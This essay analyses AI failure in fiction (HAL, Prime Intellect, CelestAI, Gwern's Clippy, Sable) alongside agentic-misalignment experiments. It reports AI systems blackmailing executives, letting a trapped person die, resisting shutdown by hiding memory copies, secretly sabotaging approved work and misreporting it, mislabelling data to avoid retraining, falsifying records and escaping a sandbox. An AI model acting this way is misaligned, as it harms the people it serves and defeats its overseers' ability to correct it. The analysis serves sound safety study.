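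### A fault that nobody can find

The spaceship Discovery is on its way to Saturn with five astronauts. David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and Whitehead, Kaminski and Hunter are in hibernation. HAL controls the navigation, the air supply and most other things on board, and Bowman and Poole joke that they are caretakers on a ship that could run itself. HAL's makers grew its artificial brain through a learning process, and such brains are far too complex for anyone to understand in detail.

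HAL reports that the AE-35 unit, a small part that keeps the antenna pointing at Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Poole goes outside in a pod and replaces it, but the old unit passes every test. Mission Control then reports that two other HAL 9000s on Earth think the ship's HAL has made a mistake. It says the crew may have to disconnect HAL temporarily and let Earth run the ship.

HAL then predicts that the replacement will fail within a day. An AE-35 unit should last about twenty years, so the chance of one failing in any given three days is about 1 in 2,400, and the chance of its replacement failing within a day is 1 in 7,300. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be about 1 in 18 million, and a mistake by HAL would be a much better explanation. But HAL suggests that the fault may lie in the wider antenna system, which could damage one unit after another. When Bowman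 asks whether something is bothering it, HAL pauses for an unusually long time and then insists that it cannot make an error.

The chief programmer, Simonson, radios that HAL is suffering from "a programming conflict" and tells the crew to disconnect it. Before he can finish, the antenna swings away from Earth and his voice fades. HAL points out that the unit has failed as predicted, and Bowman apologises for having doubted it.

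Poole goes out again, and the pod drives into him and drags his body off into space. Bowman decides to wake all three sleepers and asks HAL for manual control of their hibernation units. HAL suggests that he take a stress pill, then declares him unfit to command, and gives way only when Bowman threatens to disconnect it. As Whitehead begins to wake, HAL opens the airlock doors and the ship loses its air. The three sleepers die, but Bowman reaches an emergency shelter with oxygen and a spacesuit.

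Bowman goes to the vault that holds HAL's memory and pulls out the blocks that support higher thought, one at a time. Cutting the power instead would be difficult, because HAL has several independent supplies, and disastrous, because the ship cannot work without its automatic systems. HAL protests that Bowman is destroying its mind. It recites facts, sings "Daisy Bell" and finally speaks as if to its first teacher, Dr Chandra, saying it is ready for its first lesson.

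Bowman repairs the link with Earth, and an official named Heywood Floyd tells him the mission's real purpose. Scientists had found a black slab that someone buried on the Moon three million years ago. The slab sent a signal towards Saturn when sunlight reached it. Discovery's mission is to find out who or what was meant to receive the signal, and Bowman continues alone.

The film sends the ship to Jupiter instead. The two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL themselves, in a pod where they think it cannot hear them, but it reads their lips. HAL kills Poole, then turns off the sleepers' life support while Bowman is outside and refuses to let him back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock without a helmet. The novel devotes a chapter to HAL's motives, which the film leaves ambiguous.

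### Why HAL kills

That chapter is called "Need to Know". The mission's planners had told the three sleepers about the slab but not Bowman and Poole, who would appear on television during the flight and might give the secret away. HAL also knew the secret and had to help deceive the two men. Hiding the truth gives HAL a feeling that Clarke compares to guilt, and the conflict between truth and concealment slowly damages its mind.

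HAL starts to make mistakes that it cannot recognise. Mission Control monitors its performance over the radio link, which becomes like a conscience that HAL can no longer fully obey. HAL tries to break the link without admitting this even to itself.

Clarke writes that HAL might have coped with all this, as most people cope with their neuroses, if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. But HAL has never slept, so it does not know that it could wake up after being disconnected, and it believes that disconnection means death. It decides to defend itself and then continue the mission alone, as its emergency orders allow. Even without a fear of death, HAL would have had an instrumental reason to resist, since it could not complete the mission while disconnected.

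In *2010*, HAL's maker, Chandra, travels to the abandoned Discovery on a Soviet ship, the Leonov, and restarts HAL. He had built HAL for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", but he finds that Floyd's office ordered it to keep the slab secret. The contradiction drove HAL into a kind of paranoia. If the crew were dead, HAL could obey both instructions, because it would have nobody to deceive.

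The two novels therefore explain the killings differently. In *2001*, the contradiction causes the errors and the threat of disconnection causes the murders. Chandra's diagnosis gives HAL a reason to kill even if nobody threatens it. The plot of *2001* fits the first explanation better, because HAL could have killed Poole on his first trip outside. Poole puts the pod under HAL's control on both trips as a safety precaution, but HAL attacks only on the second, after Mission Control has ordered its disconnection.

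The remedy depends on why HAL killed. If contradictory orders were enough to make it kill, officials could have prevented the deaths by letting it tell the truth. If the threat of disconnection was also necessary, HAL lacked corrigibility, and trying to disconnect it for another reason might have been just as dangerous.

### A maker who takes the machine's side

Chandra differs from the guilty builders in earlier stories. Sledge tries to destroy the humanoids and Forbin conspires against Colossus, but Chandra crosses the solar system to repair HAL. He also has little reason to feel guilty, since he traces HAL's fault to orders that other people gave. By then he is already designing a successor, HAL 10000.

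Chandra's attachment to HAL becomes useful when the aliens begin to transform Jupiter and the Leonov has to escape. The crew needs HAL's help with Discovery's engines, but their plan will leave HAL behind to be destroyed. Chandra explains the danger, and HAL agrees to sacrifice itself. The aliens then preserve HAL's mind without a body, as a companion for Bowman. In the 1984 film of *2010*, the crew at first lies to HAL about the danger.

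The novel's scene is an appealing reversal of the first book, because HAL accepts its own destruction once someone is honest with it. But it is a poor model for a safety plan, since the Leonov's crew depend on HAL's consent for their lives and have no guarantee of getting it.

### Who was overseeing HAL?

The officials who order the secrecy do the most damage, because they create HAL's conflict and hide it from the two men best placed to notice its effects. Bowman sensibly asks HAL what is troubling it, but he does not know that HAL is keeping a secret. After the deaths, Floyd congratulates Bowman on his handling of the crisis and says they can discuss the cause of HAL's breakdown later.

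Mission Control compared HAL with two machines of the same design and correctly identified a conflict in HAL's programming. But it sent the order to disconnect HAL over a link that HAL controlled, and HAL could hear it. Earth was more than an hour away by radio, so the crew could not get a quick answer by any other route.

Bowman and Poole trusted HAL's record too much. When the first unit passed its tests, Bowman suggested that HAL might have made a mistake, but Poole thought their test equipment was more likely to be wrong. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020, written in the 1990s), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's narrative, since a machine that solves hard problems by taking shortcuts must sometimes be wrong, even if rarely.

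Some safeguards did work. Bowman could open the emergency shelter's door by hand, the memory vault was unlocked, and his training had covered how to disconnect HAL. Sledge and Forbin had no such way to stop their machines.

Dennett also considers whether HAL is to blame. He suggests that a breakdown under stress might reduce its responsibility, as it would a person's. If he had to defend HAL in court, he would also argue self-defence. He calls Bowman's disconnection of HAL assault rather than murder, because the memory blocks could be put back. He thinks HAL's trainers may be at fault for not explaining that disconnection is reversible.

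The defence has weak points. Mission Control's first warning, which HAL heard, said that any disconnection would be temporary. HAL may not have understood the word or believed it. Dennett adds that HAL might have thought the mission would fail without it, but the same warning described control from Earth as perfectly satisfactory. Killing three unconscious men who had threatened nobody is harder still to excuse. But in a passage on LitCharts, Bowman reflects that if such a breakdown could happen to a man, it could happen to HAL, and his bitterness begins to fade.

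### The Summit Bridge experiments

In Clarke's plot, HAL faces both conflicting instructions and a threat to switch it off, so readers can only guess how much each contributed to its behavior. Experiments can test the two separately. In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which AI agents faced similar pressures. It used the term *agentic misalignment* for cases where a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to keep its position or achieve its goal.

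In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 played Alex, an agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the company's email that the new technology chief, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with a system that had a more global outlook. It also found evidence that Johnson was having an extramarital affair. With seven minutes left, it considered accepting its replacement, then sent him a message hinting that it would expose the affair, though nobody had told it to threaten anyone.

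Anthropic then gave text versions of such situations to 16 models from several developers, usually running each 100 times. It varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's new direction. In the tests with a goal conflict but no threat of replacement, the harmful option was to give confidential military blueprints to a supposed rival that shared the model's goal and had asked for them. The table shows how often seven of the models chose the harmful option.

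| Model | Blackmail: both pressures | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

In control versions with neither pressure, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Llama 4 Maverick in a single run. The pressures therefore caused the behaviour, but affected models differently. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when its replacement had the same goals, whereas GPT-4.1 did so only when it also had a goal to defend. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others expressed doubt that the new system would share their priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour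 came from self-preservation and how much from poor reasoning about the company's interests.

In a more extreme test, closer to HAL's use of the airlock, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Anthropic left out models that sometimes cancelled the alert when they had no motive to. Seven of the remaining ten let the executive die in more than half of their runs.

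Directly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, among other prohibitions, reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37% but did not eliminate the behavior.

Anthropic's practical advice would have been useful to Discovery's planners. Anthropic recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, being cautious about giving a model strongly worded goals, and considering what a model knows compared with what the people around it need to know. HAL could let the air out of the ship without anyone's approval, and it had to keep a secret from the two men it worked with.

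### The objection that the tests were stories

Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make Claude more likely to behave harmfully. They also removed the alternatives, so that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and nobody who could overrule him was available. The model had to choose between failure and harm, while an agent in a real company could usually complain to someone or wait.

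The scenarios also read like fiction. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the rule that a gun shown in the first act must later go off. A model that finds both an affair and a shutdown deadline may infer that the plot requires blackmail, perhaps because it has learnt from stories like Clarke's.

The control versions partly answer this objection. They also contained the compromising information, and the models did not use it, so a secret alone was not enough to cause blackmail. But with no threat or goal conflict, the controls also gave the models much less of a story to complete, so they cannot rule out that the models were following a plot.

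Anthropic's second reply comes from an experiment in which it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5% of those where it called it a test. If it had only been playing along with an obvious exercise, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it believes, and Anthropic does not treat the result as conclusive.

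In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has since happened. After a software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was less serious than blackmail over an affair, but researchers had not staged it.

### What newer models do

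The models in the table are well out of date. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer resort to blackmail in these tests, although it does not consider the wider problem solved. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96%, which suggests that better training accounts for much of the change.

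Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in summer 2026, using simulated workplaces and models from six developers. In one simulation, an operator told Google's Gemini to shut down gracefully. Gemini first made a public copy of its memory, and when the operator asked it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another. In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had approved on an AI model. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly prevented the experiment from having any effect. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it reported success and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. Ten of the other models never secretly blocked the experiment in 200 runs, though many of them openly blocked or changed the work without permission.

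Other models failed by obeying. When a fictional company founder asked an assistant to help him hide a payment to himself from investors, DeepSeek V4 falsified the records in all 20 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Some models overreacted and sent warnings from the founder's laptop when they could have just refused to help. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its company was exaggerating a safety result. After managers dismissed its concerns and the system blocked its messages to outsiders, it helped a nervous employee write a harmless-looking question about the testing method, which she posted in a channel that researchers at other companies read.

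These rates are rough, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored them to particular models. Anthropic found similar partial progress when it studied incidents in which Claude had misbehaved while under instructions to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulation based on one of these incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than the earlier Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning.

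In the experiment closest to HAL's false fault reports, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they told the models that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When it was told that the wrong label would lead to this training instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. When it had an explicit option to decline, it gave the wrong label only 4.4% of the time.

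Lynch and colleagues worry that one AI system could sabotage work it objects to, while a second system asked to check the first shares the objection and keeps quiet. In Clarke's novel, by contrast, the two HALs on Earth report that the one aboard Discovery is wrong.

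## Prime Intellect and CelestAI: machines that grant wishes

Bowman can stop HAL because HAL controls only one ship. In two later stories, a machine remakes the whole world by giving people what they want, without rebelling against its goal. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which the New Orleans programmer Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and put online in 2002, is about a computer that must obey Asimov's Three Laws. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), fan fiction by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is about a computer-game character ordered to satisfy human values.

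Williams's novel contains extreme sexual and violent scenes, including torture, and Williams warns readers about them on its website.

### Lawrence and the circuit breakers

Lawrence, a computer scientist, builds a series of talking computers that follow the Three Laws. He keeps the source code secret so that no army can remove the Laws. The chip company ChipTec then offers him new chips that signal to one another faster than light, and he uses them to build a much larger machine, Prime Intellect.

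After a man with a rifle opens fire in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to let Lawrence appear on stage again. Lawrence threatens to order it to let him, but the First Law, which requires it to protect humans, outranks the Second, which requires it to obey them. He could delete the link between live television and snipers from its memory, but he is too proud of its first independent act to do so. He later works out that the army staged the attack to see what the machine would do.

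The army wants weapons, and ChipTec plans to close the project in two months. With Lawrence's job and its own existence at stake, Prime Intellect studies the test data on the chips. In less than a minute it discovers that the same effect can move matter. It demonstrates this by teleporting one of the military visitors across the site without asking him.

Lawrence hurriedly tries to add new rules. Prime Intellect accepts a ban on altering a person without permission and a ban on reading people's minds to predict what they will do. It rejects a ban on using technology to change a person's surroundings without permission, because this conflicts with what the First Law is already making it do.

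A morphine overdose has just stopped the heart of Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old cancer patient in a nearby hospital. A nurse, AnneMarie Davis, had been stealing her painkillers for years, so a dose her chart lists as normal for her is enough to kill her. Prime Intellect restarts her heart and removes the morphine, then the tumours. Caroline is unconscious and has not given permission, but Lawrence ranked the new rule against altering people without permission one level below the rule against causing death, so it gives way when a life is in danger.

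Lawrence realises what is happening and knows he could still trip the circuit breakers in the basement, but he can't bring himself to do it because he loves the machine. He also admits to himself that he built it to prove he could, without caring much about the long-term outcome. While he sits outside, Prime Intellect copies itself into blocks of silicon, learns from a medical encyclopaedia that old age kills everyone, and makes the world's nuclear weapons harmless. An officer has already ordered a nuclear strike on the site, but it can no longer work.

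In a later commentary, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams criticizes Lawrence for letting the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it. Williams says that no theory of advanced AI is needed to see that this is a very bad idea.

### Caroline's revolt

Prime Intellect then rebuilds the universe as Cyberspace, a world it controls completely, in an event people call the Change. Nobody can die for good any more, and almost any wish comes true. Caroline, young and healthy again, hates this new world. She becomes a Death Jockey, one of a group who die for sport under contracts that keep Prime Intellect from stepping in until the last moment, when it revives them. She uses one of these contracts to take revenge on AnneMarie, who ends up doing nothing but stimulating the pleasure centres of her own brain.

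Nearly six hundred years after the Change, Caroline learns that Prime Intellect has shut down four hundred worlds inhabited by aliens because the aliens might one day threaten people. She goes to confront Lawrence, who lives alone on an island on his own planet and makes visitors pass a dangerous test to reach him. Most who pass do so by repairing a wrecked spaceship, but Caroline builds a boat from its parts and crosses the ocean in 186 days.

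She has come to accuse a man she thinks of as a god, but she finds him tired and sorry. Lawrence tells her that he would have smashed the machine if he had foreseen its power, although he had a chance to cut the electricity and did not take it. Since that first night, Prime Intellect has let him look at its workings but not change them. He has spent centuries watching for signs that it might break down.

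Lawrence also shows Caroline how Prime Intellect decides whether to act. It divides the harm of acting by the harm of not acting, and if the result is below 1, the Laws force it to act. The figure for reversing the Change is 4.6, so Prime Intellect estimates that reversal would do more than four times as much harm as leaving things alone. Caroline tries to raise its estimate of the harm of not reversing the Change, rather than argue that reversal would be painless.

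| What Caroline or Lawrence says | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Caroline has not considered herself human since the Change | 3.8 |
| People like AnneMarie may never be human again | 3.2 |
| More people will fall into the same trap as time passes | 2.8 |
| Given enough time, everybody will | 1.4 |
| So the Change will cause more death than it prevents | about 1.12 |
| Lawrence agrees with her | 1.002 |
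| Lawrence asks Prime Intellect to stimulate his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

The last step is a request that Prime Intellect has to obey, and the request makes Lawrence, the machine's maker, evidence for Caroline's case. Prime Intellect must now reverse the Change, but Lawrence has warned Caroline that it lacks the resources. Cyberspace collapses, and the two wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people and no trace of civilisation. They walk to the Ozarks, a range of hills in the central United States, and have children in the hope of restarting the human race. Lawrence dies forty-two years after the collapse. Caroline dies thirty-one years after him, having told her eldest daughter the whole story and sworn her to secrecy.

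### Did they get out?

Taken at face value, the ending means that the machine is gone and people can live and die naturally again. In his commentary, Williams suggests another possibility, an "unwritten Chapter 9" in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace. Prime Intellect would then still be serving them. Having learnt that it can't rely entirely on people's own ideas of what they need, it would have given these two a hard life in the wilderness because that suited them. Williams's unfinished sequel, which he describes in *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, though he adds that it won't be quite that simple.

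Lawrence's warning about resources supports this second reading, since a machine that could not rebuild the old universe might still be able to make a convincing copy of one planet. Caroline and Lawrence could not settle the matter with any test, because if they were living in a copy, anything they measured would be part of it.

If the escape is real, it was a catastrophe for the rest of humanity. By Lawrence's account, humans had come to outnumber the people of all four hundred alien worlds, but after the collapse he and Caroline find nobody else. Many of those humans had been glad to be rid of pain and death. Caroline objects to a machine that settled everyone's future without asking, yet she and Lawrence also decide it for everyone, in a single conversation.

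### Hanna's game

At the start of *Friendship Is Optimal*, the toy company Hasbro hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*. Hanna, the studio's chief executive and one of the world's leading experts on AI, builds an AI to play Princess Celestia, the ruler of the ponies. Fans call the AI CelestAI. According to the fan-run website TV Tropes, CelestAI's one basic drive is "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies".

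CelestAI studies its players and gives each of them companions and adventures that suit them unusually well. It designs better hardware for itself and then offers people a permanent move into the game, called emigration. This requires a brain scan that destroys the brain, after which CelestAI runs the person's mind as a pony in a world called Equestria. Hanna has ruled out forcing anyone, so each person has to agree first.

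At first a few people emigrate, and eventually nearly everyone does. Each departure leaves fewer people to keep shops, farms and hospitals going, so life gets worse for those who stay and the offer looks better. Hanna emigrates too and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister. CelestAI then takes the earth apart to make more computing hardware and spreads to other stars. The ponies live on happily in worlds it fitted to them.

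### A definition of "human"

A machine that serves human beings needs a way to recognise them, and it treats anything it doesn't recognise as human as either a threat or raw material. Lawrence defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens. So when Prime Intellect weighs a very small risk to people against the lives of aliens on four hundred worlds, it gives the aliens no weight, even though they have never harmed anyone. Lawrence insists that the aliens are only inactive, but he concedes that they have little chance of being switched on again.

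CelestAI reaches a similar result without fearing aliens. It has been told to satisfy human values, and with more matter it can satisfy them better and for longer. One of the frightening ideas TV Tropes lists for the story is what planets with intelligent life must go through as CelestAI harvests their resources. In the town example from the discussion of Williamson's humanoids, the machine reduced freedom to zero because its goal covered only safety. CelestAI's goal similarly leaves out everyone who is not human.

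Prime Intellect also has trouble deciding who is human. It can easily recognise a human body, but in Cyberspace many people give theirs up, and some turn themselves into animals. So it now relies on a different definition, in which a human is something that began in a human body and still has desires for Prime Intellect to satisfy. Caroline sees that this is circular, because the Laws require Prime Intellect to serve human beings, and it identifies human beings partly by whether it can serve them. Her whole attack depends on that weakness. She only has to persuade the machine that people who have stopped wanting anything new are no longer human, which would mean that the Change killed them.

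Lawrence might have chosen a wider definition, such as any creature that can suffer. That would have saved the aliens, but the First Law would then also have required Prime Intellect to protect gazelles from lions and find the lions other food. It is hard to think of a definition that nobody would later want to change, so it is a serious matter that both machines' definitions were fixed at launch.

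### Manufactured consent

CelestAI could not operate on someone's brain against their will, as Williamson's humanoids do to Sledge, because Hanna's rule requires it to get a person's consent before uploading them. But the rule doesn't limit what CelestAI may do to get that consent. Since emigration lets it satisfy a person's values far more fully, getting a yes becomes an instrumental goal. TV Tropes points out that CelestAI understands human psychology so well that it could arrange events to make almost anyone agree, and gives the character Lars as its example.

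This is *manufactured consent*, agreement obtained by controlling the circumstances in which a person decides. It doesn't have to involve lying. Suppose a woman firmly wants to stay on earth and has only a 1% chance of weakening and saying yes on any given day. A single yes is permanent, so she has to refuse every time. If CelestAI asks her every day, and each day is independent of the last, the chance that she holds out for a year is 0.99^365, or about 2.5%. A machine that could predict her moods would not need to ask every day, because it could ask on the day her friends left or her mother died.

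People give less weight to consent when the person asking for it has caused the need. A doctor who secretly made a patient ill could not defend the operation by producing a signed consent form. CelestAI's later offers are similar, because its earlier offers emptied the towns, and this makes the people who remain want to leave. A better rule would have let people change their minds afterwards and forbidden the machine to worsen their alternatives. Somebody would still have to check that CelestAI was following the rule, and would be much less capable than CelestAI of spotting loopholes in time to close them.

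Prime Intellect shows a different weakness in rules about permission. Lawrence forbade it to work out what goes on inside people's minds, and it obeys. But people can tell it to stimulate one neuron after another, and tell it which ones they enjoy. Prime Intellect treats this as a physical task they have ordered, so the Second Law requires it to obey. Each request is voluntary, but a person who makes enough of them never asks for anything else again. Lawrence's ban also stops Prime Intellect from looking into the mind of someone like AnneMarie to check whether she still wants what she asked for.

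### Why the builders cannot change the goal

Prime Intellect locks Lawrence out of his own machine because of how the First Law is worded. The Law forbids it to let people come to harm through inaction, so a new rule that would make it stand by while someone died counts as a cause of harm. It accepts the two rules that still let it rescue Caroline and rejects the one that would prevent the rescue. It then applies the same reasoning to any future edit, since Lawrence might make a mistake, and takes away his power to make changes. It won't even show him the code it wrote for itself at the time of the Change, because it fears what might follow.

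CelestAI's goal would have a similar effect. If Hanna noticed how odd it was to make human happiness depend on ponies and asked to delete the words "and ponies", CelestAI would judge the request by its existing goal, under which a future with fewer ponies is worse. The phrase is there because a toy company commissioned a game. It would have been easy to delete before launch, but afterwards it determines what kind of body every surviving human will have.

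Williams says Lawrence's "real failure" was building a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong. Williams also thinks Prime Intellect needed a separate set of deeper goals, an ethical system that took priority over its duty to meet immediate human desires. That might well have helped the aliens and AnneMarie, but it would not have made the machine corrigible, because a system can resist changes to a flawed ethical code as strongly as changes to a flawed list of orders.

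A single badly worded sentence is a convenient device for a story, but real AI systems don't get their goals from one. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan-fiction site FIMFiction, complains that nobody has built anything like CelestAI. Developers do not give a system a goal such as satisfying values through friendship and ponies and then watch it reason its way to improving itself. The post's claim that no existing system is an agent is now out of date, but its main point still holds. Developers shape a model with enormous numbers of examples and ratings, and nobody has written down the goals it ends up pursuing. This removes the danger of a careless phrase, but it also means that nobody can find the fault by rereading the goal, as a reader of Iceman's story can.

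### Are these good endings?

Readers of *Friendship Is Optimal* disagree about whether its ending is happy. TV Tropes treats the story as cosmic horror and says that some people took it for wish-fulfilment and needed the horror explained to them.

The readers who like the ending have a strong case. About sixty million people die every year in the real world, many after long illness, and nobody asks for their consent either. CelestAI's ponies don't die. CelestAI has to satisfy people's values rather than maximise their pleasure, so someone who cares about difficult work or honest friends should get those, within the limits of a pony's life. A post with the same title as the story, *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for another science-fiction series, adds that other people in the story are also trying to build powerful AI. It argues that humanity was absurdly lucky to survive in recognisable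 form, compared with what those people might have built, although the writer would still want stricter rules on consent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the same intuition in "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story he published on the website LessWrong in 2009. A man named Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars with a younger body and a beautiful stranger in the room. A wrinkled figure explains that an AI has set out to make people happy. Its programmer had forbidden it to alter their minds, and it calculated that unaltered men and women would never make each other as happy as partners built for the purpose. It has therefore sent the men to Mars and the women to Venus, separating Grass from his wife, and given them all new partners. The AI must shut down once nine-tenths of humanity want it dead, and it expects that they will, but the shutdown will not bring anyone home.

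Everyone in the story is healthy and free of pain. Several readers commented that they would take this world over the present one. Yudkowsky replied that he probably would too, since people are dying now and the new arrangement would leave more time to build a better AI. Preferring that world is compatible with thinking that Grass has suffered a dreadful wrong.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument for the other side in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an *experience machine* that could make people feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their brains. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things and not only experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has constructed for them. If he is right, a life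 can feel perfect and still lack something that matters.

His example fits AnneMarie almost exactly. It fits the rest of Cyberspace less well, because Caroline meets real people there and drives one of them mad. But she has nothing to struggle against. Williams compares this with the expert card counters he knew in casinos, who had mastered the game so completely that they could barely hide their boredom while thousands of dollars changed hands. He still thinks humanity needs such machines, because its own values have reached the limit of what they can sanely handle.

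People may also refuse Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and to choose whether to leave. About half chose to stay. This weakens the claim that everyone prefers reality, and suggests that a contented pony's wish to remain in Equestria is little evidence of whether she was right to go.

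Nozick's customers leave the tank every two years to choose their next experiences, so they can regularly reconsider. But people who emigrate to Equestria can't return, because they no longer have bodies, and before long Earth is gone too.

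## Takeover stories written by people who work on AI risk

CelestAI appears again briefly in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning. In it, a program that has just become aware of itself wonders which fictional AI it resembles, settles on a villain called Clippy, and starts to behave like one. Branwen wrote the story to show how methods that already existed might lead to a takeover. Three more works of this kind appeared in 2025: the story of an AI named Sable in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forecast in story form called *AI 2027*, and Max Harms's novel *Red Heart*. All these writers study or write about AI risk, and they use their plots to make a technical argument.

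### A program that thinks it may be Clippy

Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* begins with a referee's report. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook has to add error bars to a paper, so he reruns his experiment. His program, HQU, attempts huge numbers of tasks and keeps whatever earns it more reward. An international agreement requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for larger runs, which would make him miss his deadline. His run is just small enough to be exempt, so he starts it and goes out to bars in San Francisco.

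At three in the morning, with nobody watching, HQU begins to think of itself as an agent in a world. It works out that MoogleBook is training it and that its reward is just another piece of software. One of the texts it is learning to predict, taken from an old website, describes an AI named Clippy that behaves well at first and later turns on people to make paperclips. The text was still in the training data because MoogleBook's censors had removed only politically sensitive terms, and their list did not include "paperclip".

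To predict Clippy's next words, HQU plays the part and notices that Clippy's history matches its own. It gives a 1-in-100,000 probability that it is Clippy. Even this small chance matters because HQU also imagines Clippy winning, taking over the computers that set its reward and raising the reward as high as it likes. If an ordinary task earns 1 unit and Clippy's victory would earn 10 million, a 1-in-100,000 chance of victory is worth 100 units. HQU therefore begins to favour the things Clippy would do.

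HQU then treats its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy. If Clippy is a hundred times as likely as a harmless program to try breaking into a computer, one attempt raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a second raises them to 1 in 10. This is bad reasoning, because a harmless program that had started to wonder whether it was Clippy would make the same attempts. But HQU acts on the belief, which makes it true. It breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to a stranger's computer, and from then on Gwern calls it Clippy.

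Researchers have since run experiments on whether stories about dangerous AIs affect real models. Gwern's plot depends on such an effect less than it seems to, because HQU already wants reward as a result of its training and gets only its plan from the old website. It knows that people would call the plan cheating and does not care.

Clippy does not know whether MoogleBook has noticed the escape. If it has, a single copy hiding on one machine is doomed, so Clippy decides to move fast. Gwern calls this the biggest mistake it will ever make, because nobody has noticed anything. The alarms have failed, and there is no auditor who might have found the run suspicious. Clippy steals money, rents computing power and spreads to about a billion devices within days. It also sets people against one another online, beginning with the researchers best able to understand what is happening.

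The American government has an AI designed for safety, LevAIthan. Its designers split it into many parts, each less capable than a person, which communicate only in messages that people can read. This keeps it safe but makes it so slow that it takes most of a day to conclude "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers who read this have no authority to push the button, so they run LevAIthan again and start checking its work. Clippy destroys the laboratory before they finish.

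By the end of the week, governments and companies have shut down much of the internet. The shutdown hurts law-abiding businesses more than it hurts Clippy, and Clippy completes a far stronger successor. The successor wipes out humanity within a month, then launches the world's remaining missiles towards the stars in case anything there could ever interrupt its reward.

The researcher never learns what he started, and he feels less than any builder in the older stories. On the first night he wakes up anxious about his settings, tells himself that nobody will blame him, and goes back to sleep. During the week he loses a casual investment in a cryptocurrency that Clippy robs, has a paper accepted by a leading conference, and argues about politics online.

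Late in the story, the narrator concedes at length that Clippy does not really think, plan or want anything, but adds, "(The deaths, however, are real.)" This is a joke about critics who expect a machine without a mind to be harmless. The argument from instrumental goals also implies that such a machine could be dangerous, because it does not depend on the machine having feelings.

Gwern also published an annotated version of the story with references to research papers. The references show that many parts of the story were plausible in 2022, but not that they would combine as they do in it. The narrator attributes the decisive step, in which a fairly small program suddenly understands its situation, to luck.

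A milder version of the breakout has since happened. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models it was testing in a sealed environment had got onto the internet. According to its statement, quoted in a Townhall column, the models inferred that the AI company Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke into its systems to look for them. Like HQU, they were trying to get a better score, but they sought only the answers to one test, and OpenAI's security team noticed them.

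### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mostly argument, but in the middle of the book Yudkowsky and Soares tell one story of how superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could cause human extinction. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

A company called Galvanic has trained Sable, an AI that has a long memory and reasons in a form people cannot read. Before releasing it, Galvanic runs it overnight on a vast number of chips to see whether it can solve famous math problems. Training has given Sable preferences that nobody intended, along with habits that keep it from thinking about escape. During the night it develops new ways of thinking, and the habits do not carry over to them. It concludes that it could get more of what it wants if Galvanic did not control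 it.

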